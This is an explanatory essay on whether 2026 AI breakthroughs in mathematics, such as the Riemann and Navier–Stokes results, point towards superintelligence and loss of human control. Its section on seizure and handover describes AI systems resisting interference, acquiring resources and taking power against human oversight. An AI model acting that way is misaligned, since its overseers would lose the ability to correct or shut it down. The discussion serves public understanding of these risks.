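# Do AI Gains in Mathematics Mean Loss of Human Control? The Argument and the Calls to Halt Superintelligence

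## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been unproved for 167 years. Within a day, on Sunday 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might not keep control of it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded within about two days of the proof that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Giella (2026) gathered the reactions for Newsweek in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

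### The argument, step by step

Wang's post supplies most of the reasoning in between. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported for Fortune, Wang wrote that AI models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". The obstacles that remain, on this view, are practical know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. Wang then found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. With Ansari's conclusion added, the argument runs like this:

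1. AI now outperforms people at hard mathematical reasoning.
2. This ability extends, or soon will, to other fields, and above all to AI research.
3. Automated AI research leads to superintelligence.
4. People could not control superintelligence.
5. So governments or companies should halt its development.

Few people assert all five together. Wang does not go as far as calling for a halt. After the backlash, Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model as evidence of good leadership. The word "unconstrained" also limits Wang's version of premise 4, since it leaves open that people could control a constrained process. Ansari had backed limits on superintelligence before the events of that weekend.

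Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Even the claim about mathematics is open to doubt. Alpöge guided Claude through the proof, so someone could accept that mathematicians with AI now outperform mathematicians without it and still doubt that AI outperforms people on its own. The extension to other fields could fail because mathematics is unusual. A proof checker, a program such as Lean that confirms every step of a formally written proof, can verify a model's answers easily and reliably, and most work has no equivalent. AI could take over AI research entirely and still fall short of superintelligence if experiments stay slow and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Superintelligence could also arrive and do as its developers ask, in which case premise 4 is false.

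Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. That figure covers only this route to loss of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control in varying degrees through AI far below superintelligence, so refuting premise 2 or 3 would not show that people are safe.

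Unlike the other four premises, premise 5 requires a judgement about trade-offs. A halt would delay whatever medicine, science and wealth superintelligence might bring, and a country that stopped alone might fall behind one that carried on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quantify this trade-off in a model of two rival states. They set the value of winning the race safely at 1, write C for the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

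If the model leaves out the rival and counts not building as zero, building is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good success would be. This value turns negative once C passes about 5.7. Someone who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as success would be good should therefore build (the value is 0.55), while someone who thinks it would be a hundred times as bad should not, even if the two agree about every fact. Supporting a halt therefore doesn't require confidence in premise 4, because even a modest chance of losing control is enough to justify a halt if the loss would be large enough. Including the rival complicates matters, because a state that pauses alone may still suffer the catastrophe if the other carries on.

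### Superintelligence, alignment and the labs

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that no definition is generally agreed on; theirs requires superiority in virtually all economically relevant domains. Giella defines it more loosely, as AI with intellect beyond human capability, while Wang wrote of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The choice of definition matters to the argument because, under a loose enough one, a program that proves theorems nobody else could prove is already superintelligent, and premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary. A system could settle every open question in number theory and still not meet the demanding definition, because it was mediocre at running a laboratory or negotiating a contract.

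Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic and Meta. Their main physical input is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. According to Lichtenberg, Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. When a lab divides up its compute, it also decides how much to use for recursive self-improvement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on all labs to use the vast majority of their compute for serving customers rather than for AI that improves itself.

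Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. It differs from control, though people often confuse the two. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment is enough for control, because a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable. But they argue that it isn't necessary, because good enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system in check, much as a bank employs people it doesn't fully trust and limits what each of them can do. Premise 4 therefore combines two claims, that developers won't manage to align superintelligence and that no safeguards would control it if they didn't. Alignment also depends on whose intentions the system follows, so a system can serve its developers faithfully and still serve everybody else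 badly.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and philosophers had worked for years before Wang's post on what it would take for people to control a machine that acts by itself. They did so because of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2016) explains that in arms talks the phrase refers to control over the selection and engagement of targets. One of the concept's originators, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, stresses that this control is a set of processes and rules rather than a physical grip on the weapon.

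Article 36 (2016) based the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer signals, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not really have control either. Control therefore has to be substantial in some way, and "meaningful" marks that threshold. Article 36 proposed that meaningful control requires that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent, that its users have accurate information about it and the setting, that someone be able to judge and intervene in time, and that someone be accountable. It follows that, in settings of equal complexity, people have less control the longer a machine runs by itself and the wider the area it covers, which applies well beyond weapons.

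Critics found the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague. A writer for Just Security feared that without a definition it would be only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a proposal to replace "meaningful" with "mindful". Article 36 had already answered that any adjective, whether "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", leaves the same question open. That seems right, but it also means that the phrase settles nothing until someone defines it, which governments still haven't done. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve meaningful human control. That same week, the 128 states in the relevant UN convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*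 (2026).

Philosophers have made more progress in defining human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if these had been different, its behavior would have changed accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and labeled its new pictures correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results alone don't establish tracking, because a system can follow the wrong feature and still be right as long as the right feature accompanies it.

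Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from ordinary moral judgement. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. The condition can fail even if nobody means harm. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

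On this account, having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control, since that human may lack the information or the options to change anything that matters. A human doesn't always need to be involved at the last moment either, because people can exercise control earlier, through design, rules and training. Even a highly autonomous machine could therefore in principle stay under human control. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is culpable.

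Veluwenkamp notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase has since spread to many other settings. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) explains that it appeals because people now have to supervise systems that operate at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities, where "mere" control is not enough. In a hypothetical frontier lab, AI systems design the next model and an engineer approves every change. Tracking fails if the systems would continue in the same direction even when the engineers had good reason to change course. Tracing fails if nobody at the lab understands what the new model can do, even if an engineer has approved every change. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang worried superintelligence could advance research too fast for people to understand or monitor, which is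 primarily a worry about tracing. People have meaningful human control when they understand enough, and can intervene early enough, for outcomes to follow their reasons.

### Seizure and handover

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down the AI systems that shape their future, though writers also use the phrase for milder things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that existing definitions differed in several ways, and it sorted cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Uuk and colleagues summarize its three degrees as deviation, where the harm is minor and easy to interrupt; bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can stop it; and strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and lasting. Premise 4 concerns the strict kind.

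People could lose control in two ways. One is a seizure, in which AI systems act against human oversight and take power. The usual explanation is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to acquire resources and resist interference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a seizure to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which a covertly organised group overthrew an established government within a day and ruled for 17 years.

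In a handover, people give control to AI systems rather than having it taken from them. They delegate one decision after another, because the systems decide well and competitors who delegate move faster, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Chin describes one such path through the economy, in which capable AI spreads and displaces people from paid work, and those who can no longer earn a living also lose their autonomy. Delegation is harmless by itself, but it becomes loss of control when people can't take the decisions back.

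Speed is a poor guide to whether a loss of control is a seizure or a handover. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion of market value. The indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, though traders had spent years handing trading over to those algorithms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sensibly lists the contrast between active and passive loss separately from the contrast between quick and cumulative loss.

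It is more useful to ask whether AI systems seize control or people hand it over, because the remedies differ. Alignment would greatly reduce the risk of seizure, since a system that pursues what its developers intend has no reason to overpower them. It would do much less to prevent handover, in which the systems do what people ask and people keep asking for more. Some people in the industry welcome that outcome. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected humanity to end up permanently under the rule of a hopefully benevolent AI, and preferred this to the alternative of everyone dying. Teslo found that many in San Francisco's AI circles counted it among the better outcomes. Wang rejected this view, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

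### Pause, prohibition and ceiling

"Halt" in premise 5 can mean three policies. A pause stops development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, requested a six-month pause. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or in force until someone lifts it. A capability ceiling is an agreed level of ability that developers may not exceed without showing adequate safeguards. These categories can overlap. In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, along with "strong public buy-in". A prohibition with such conditions is hard to distinguish from a long pause.

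## What has AI achieved in mathematics, and how fast?

In 2023, language models could write fluent essays but often got long multiplication wrong, and people mocked them for it, as djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems. Three former medallists graded its answers at 35 points out of 42, according to The Decoder. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but adds that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success on them is little evidence that a model can solve problems nobody has solved.

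### From known answers to open problems

Many of AI's first attempts at open problems were on the conjectures of Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on a website. The site had 1,179 by early 2026, some central to their fields and others minor curiosities. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 went from "open" to "solved" on the site, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, though a few turned out to have old solutions that nobody had noticed. AI models then began to help with more of them, mostly minor ones, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Around that time, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that an olympiad gold medal was still a good baseline for what to expect from the best models.

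AI soon surpassed that baseline. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

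On 19 July, a counterexample found by AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a rule for moving points in space is built from polynomials and stretches or squeezes space by the same amount everywhere, then you can always work out where a point started from where it ended up. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who would later announce the Riemann proof, posted a rule that meets these conditions but sends three different points to the same place. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. By the next morning, Lean had confirmed the result. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* on 21 July that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London still thought a delicate 150-page proof was beyond AI, because models tended to bridge gaps with plausible filler.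 Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a 166-page proof.

In between, around the start of August, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of its Astra model, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at public prices. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write.) eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that people prepared the papers with Astra's help and that the model translated every proof into Lean. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. He was right that this matters, since ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a much more reliable model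 than ten in a thousand.

### How the systems find proofs

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then improves its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers to a problem, and the training process adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Mathematics suits this method because it is a verifiable domain, meaning a computer can check quickly and reliably whether an answer is right. If the answer to an exercise is 3,187, a short program can grade a million attempts overnight. A proof has no single number to compare, but Lean can check it if the model writes it in Lean's language.

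The second ingredient is time. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length, working through cases, abandoning dead ends and building on what it has found. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in a 2025 post on X, quoted by The Decoder, that the company's first reasoning model thought for seconds, while the olympiad model thought for hours. A colleague on the olympiad team told Scientific American that the extra hours brought surprising gains.

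Having a model think for longer eventually becomes impractical because people won't wait three years for a reply. So developers run many copies of a model at once, as agents that can use tools and send each other messages. According to Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), a team of agents is less efficient than one agent thinking for the same total time, because no member has the whole context. Brown also conceded that there is not yet good science on teams of this size.

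In the last step, a model rewrites the agents' argument from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, which formally checks it and filters out the plausible filler that Buzzard worried about.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether it can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

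On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a blowup. In their example, a vortex of fluid spirals inward and stretches out while a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force, so the result resolves it. The more natural case, in which a fluid blows up without an external force, remained open.

OpenAI had started only a week earlier, on 1 September, when staff set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others after rumours that someone had solved two of them. The model had been in training only since 28 August, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which collects OpenAI's figures. Its agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes,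 and they reached a solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The paper is 166 pages long.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Patel estimated that one person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to think that much. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which makes the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the Navier–Stokes solution alone cost at least $15 million, but he apparently included the cost of the other problems.

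Everyone involved agrees that the agents' proof builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered in recent years, Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). The dispute is over whether OpenAI also used the work of two others. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted that he and Alpöge had found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction and which mathematicians saw as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method they were using on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, saying that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by quite different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs, as Scientific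 American reported. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

Even by OpenAI's account, the company knew that a breakthrough was probably within reach. That knowledge was valuable because people had spent careers on the problem without knowing whether it could be solved. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of originality than the headlines suggested, but it is strong evidence of speed, because the agents took four days to finish a proof that nobody else had finished. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own on 20 November.

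### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. The release is therefore better evidence than Navier–Stokes of what AI can do without a mathematician's help. This time OpenAI also disclosed the failures.

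OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down the results four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved roughly one in seventeen of the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

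The success rate was only 6 per cent, but specialists had failed to solve these problems. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per result was about eleven times higher, still far below the millions spent on Navier–Stokes a month before.

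Few of these results will change anything outside mathematics soon. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 would find such uses.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a simple formula estimates how many lie below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis would limit the error in that estimate. Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some trivial ones, all these zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they all lie exactly on its centre line, at 1/2. The closer the zeros are to that line, the smaller the error.

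One of the October papers had already shown that no zero lies beyond 7/8, so the predicted number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8). If the Riemann hypothesis is true and all the zeros lie on the centre line, the error is at most about x^(1/2). There are around 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. For that count, the October result allows an error of roughly 10^21, and the Riemann hypothesis one of roughly 10^12, a billion times smaller.

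In August Anthropic had asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model failed, but raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Alpöge's timeline for the successful proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

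Alpöge says he steered the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The starting point was a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain curves. It relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, which has no obvious meaning among the whole numbers, so the method could not be applied there directly. Claude suggested imitating the effect with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry information from one kind of symmetric structure to another. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) calls this the decisive idea, and Alpöge credits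 it to Claude.

The Lean version had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in it. Other mathematicians ran their own checks, including Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

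On 23 November, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic version of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent is a sum of products of the grid's entries, and the determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Those subtractions allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Claude wrote Anthropic's paper, which acknowledges that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements matched the informal claims, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries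 of math and science research into days* (2026) noted.

### How unusual is the pace?

A list of famous results could mislead, because companies publicise their successes and journalists pick the most striking. To avoid this, djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Although the ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard or useful it is, it could not have been designed to favour AI.

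By December it was no longer reasonable to suspect, as many had, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. In the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Their share in the October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372). The suspicion had been reasonable in July, because the unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a machine might find one by search, without much insight.

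Tests with known answers show an equally steep rise. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

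Forecasters had not expected this. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams reports that forecasters with strong track records gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offers one explanation for the suddenness. The company tracks how badly each model predicts text it hasn't seen, on a scale where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and when the score reached about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another, according to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). If that is right, steady improvement in prediction led to an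 abrupt improvement in solving problems. On a problem that needs fifty correct steps in a row, for example, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90 to 98 per cent raises its success rate from about one in 200 attempts to more than one in three.

### What people still supplied

People chose nearly all the problems. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, OpenAI's staff selected the 4,000 problems for October, and Bloom first worked out what the vaguer Erdős problems ought to mean. People also built most of the tools. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Human mathematicians build on their predecessors in the same way, so this hardly detracts from what the AI systems achieved.

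Expert guidance matters more for the claim that AI now outperforms people at hard mathematical reasoning. The Riemann proof, the most celebrated of these results, needed a number theorist to steer the AI, and a novice starting with the same prompt would presumably not have obtained a proof. The October results needed almost no steering, but most of them were on much less famous problems. Together, the results support the claim for a large and growing class of problems. For the very hardest problems, they support the weaker claim that an expert with AI now far outperforms experts without it.

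Asking the questions is the contribution that has changed least. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at it, and that what they came up with was "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". The nearest thing to an exception is Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. But Claude was still improving a bound that mathematicians had spent years raising.

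## Does skill at proving theorems carry over to other work?

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning better than almost any other subject, so AI success there is weaker evidence about other fields than success in a more typical field would be.

### Why mathematics moved first

The usual explanation, that a computer can check the answers, is incomplete, because AI has struggled with plenty of tasks that are easy to check. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* (30 June 2026), host Dwarkesh Patel asked why models had been so slow to learn to use ordinary websites, where anyone can see whether an order went through. He answered that the work lacks "grindability". Reinforcement learning needs many attempts from the same starting point to work out which choices led to success. A shop's website will block a program that goes through its checkout a thousand times in parallel, and building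 a copy of every website takes a lot of labour.

Mathematics has neither problem. A model can attempt the same exercise as often as its developer will pay for, and nobody has to mix chemicals or wait for a crop to grow. Developers can also make almost unlimited new problems by changing old ones, for example by removing an assumption and still requiring the answer. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, imagined a model that spends ten years extending Lean's library of mathematics without anyone checking on it. Training doesn't require a proof checker, though. Google DeepMind's first olympiad system worked in Lean, but its successor a year later worked in ordinary language.

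Suppose instead that a government wants a model to judge whether a cap on rents is good policy. The effect on house-building may take a decade to appear. The government can't rerun that decade without the cap, and a change in interest rates could hide the cap's effect. Even with perfect data, tenants with capped rents and people still looking for a flat might disagree about whether the policy had worked. The task lacks quick feedback, repeatable attempts and an agreed standard of success. A simulation could supply the first two, but its results would be only as reliable as its economic assumptions.

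An agreed standard is the hardest to supply. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, written around the start of June 2026, gives the example of the Prussian legal code of 1794, whose drafters wanted a logical structure that would cover every possible case. It ran to over 17,000 articles and still failed. The drafters left technical terms undefined, and where the code had no answer, judges had to use their own interpretation because they weren't allowed to rely on precedent. More logic could not settle what was fair, and the proofs since June don't change that. But Kucharski's point limits AI less than it seems to, because human judges and ministers can't prove what is fair either, and a model could do their work by matching their judgement.

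Developers can also train models on work that has no exact answer by scoring it against a list of criteria. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning of this kind raised a small model's score on a writing benchmark from 33.7 to 67.4. But this method rewards whatever the list's author thought to include. Patel complained to Sanderson that AI judges of writing rate bad essays highly when they have all the features a good essay is supposed to have.

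### Proof as one layer of mathematics

Some of mathematics is hard to check too. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an essay of 23 August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord describes several kinds of mathematical work, some deeper than others. The most basic is calculation, which took up about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives until machines took it over. The second is manipulating symbols, such as when solving an equation, which software has largely automated over the past 40 years. The third is proof, which AI is now automating. Ord places two kinds of work above proof, which are asking the right questions and, most important, opening new fields such as probability theory. He found very little evidence that AI could do either.

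Ord's argument about questions starts from the fact that there are more possible mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. As a rough estimate, an 80-character line written in an alphabet of 100 symbols has 100^80, or 10^160, possible versions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if even one in 10^60 is a meaningful statement, 10^100 remain, compared with roughly 10^80 particles. A machine that settled one statement every microsecond for 100 trillion years, about as long as stars will go on shining, would get through only about 3 × 10^27 of them. A mathematician therefore has to find good questions without first generating the bad ones.

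This rules out exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that AI can't ask good questions. The number of possible proofs grows just as explosively with their length, but AI finds proofs because training has taught it which steps are promising. Ord's better argument is that nobody has a good test of how valuable a question is, so developers have no reward to train with. A model would have to pick up the skill as a by-product of learning something else.

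Ord also argues that finding the right question can be half the work or more, because a yes-or-no question already contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, the person who asked whether it was true supplied 499 of them. But by Ord's own formula, a request for a proof leaves out as much information as the proof contains. For the Riemann hypothesis, the missing proof was 17 million lines long in its first Lean version. Counting bits also rates a pointless question as highly as a deep one of the same length.

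Ord's argument is stronger for new fields, where feedback can be very slow. Sanderson told Patel how group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, grew out of the search for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree. Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the key but didn't solve the problem. About fifty years later Abel proved that no such formula exists, and then Galois took the ideas about symmetry much further. The academy rejected Galois's papers, and mathematicians didn't agree on the theory's value until about a century after Lagrange's first insight. A training process that rewarded the approval of experts at the time would have penalised Galois's work.

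Patel (2026) responded to Ord on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel accepts that AI has advanced most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, but points out that it solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. This is correct, and it limits what Ord's essay can show. Even if mathematicians still have deep work to do, as Ord says, AI may take over any job that consists mainly of solving problems posed by others. Much engineering is like that, and Patel thinks AI research is too.

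People might also keep the job of choosing questions even if AI becomes better at predicting which ones will prove fruitful, because they can insist on deciding for themselves which mathematics matters. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, published on 4 December, complains that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, when they could ask what they want to happen.

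### Forecasts of uneven ability

In early 2026 Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were good at proving inequalities but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. Litt predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem by itself within ten years, and saw about a 15 per cent chance that an existing approach would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that time. Litt also gave AI a 25 per cent chance of regularly producing papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, by early 2030.

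The Navier–Stokes problem was solved in September, and the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory, was proved in November. Litt had expected someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis by adapting the proof for curves to the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude did roughly this, though they started from Stepanov's proof and Litt had in mind an older one by André Weil.

By 14 September Litt had changed position. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) starts from the premise that AI will soon be "robustly superhuman" at most or all aspects of mathematics. Litt still thought AI was arguably weaker than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results, but warned mathematicians against reorganising their profession around those gaps, because universities adapt far more slowly than models improve. That warning seems wise, given that the earlier forecast failed.

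Sanderson was more cautious in June about what a famous proof would mean, and that caution has held up better. Sanderson said AI's ability was uneven even within mathematics, since a system could solve an olympiad geometry problem in 19 seconds but struggle with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Sanderson then considered two ways AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. It might connect fields that people already understood, which would reveal little about its ability to do office work. Or it might build a large new theory, in which case it would be surprising if so much intelligence had no effect on the rest of the economy.

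The November proof looks closer to the first. Its decisive idea was to use theta lifts, an existing tool, to imitate an existing trick. The proof also fits the pattern in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), which sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Mathematicians may find more new theory in the proof. For now, by Sanderson's test, it is only weak evidence about what AI can do outside mathematics.

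### Tests outside mathematics

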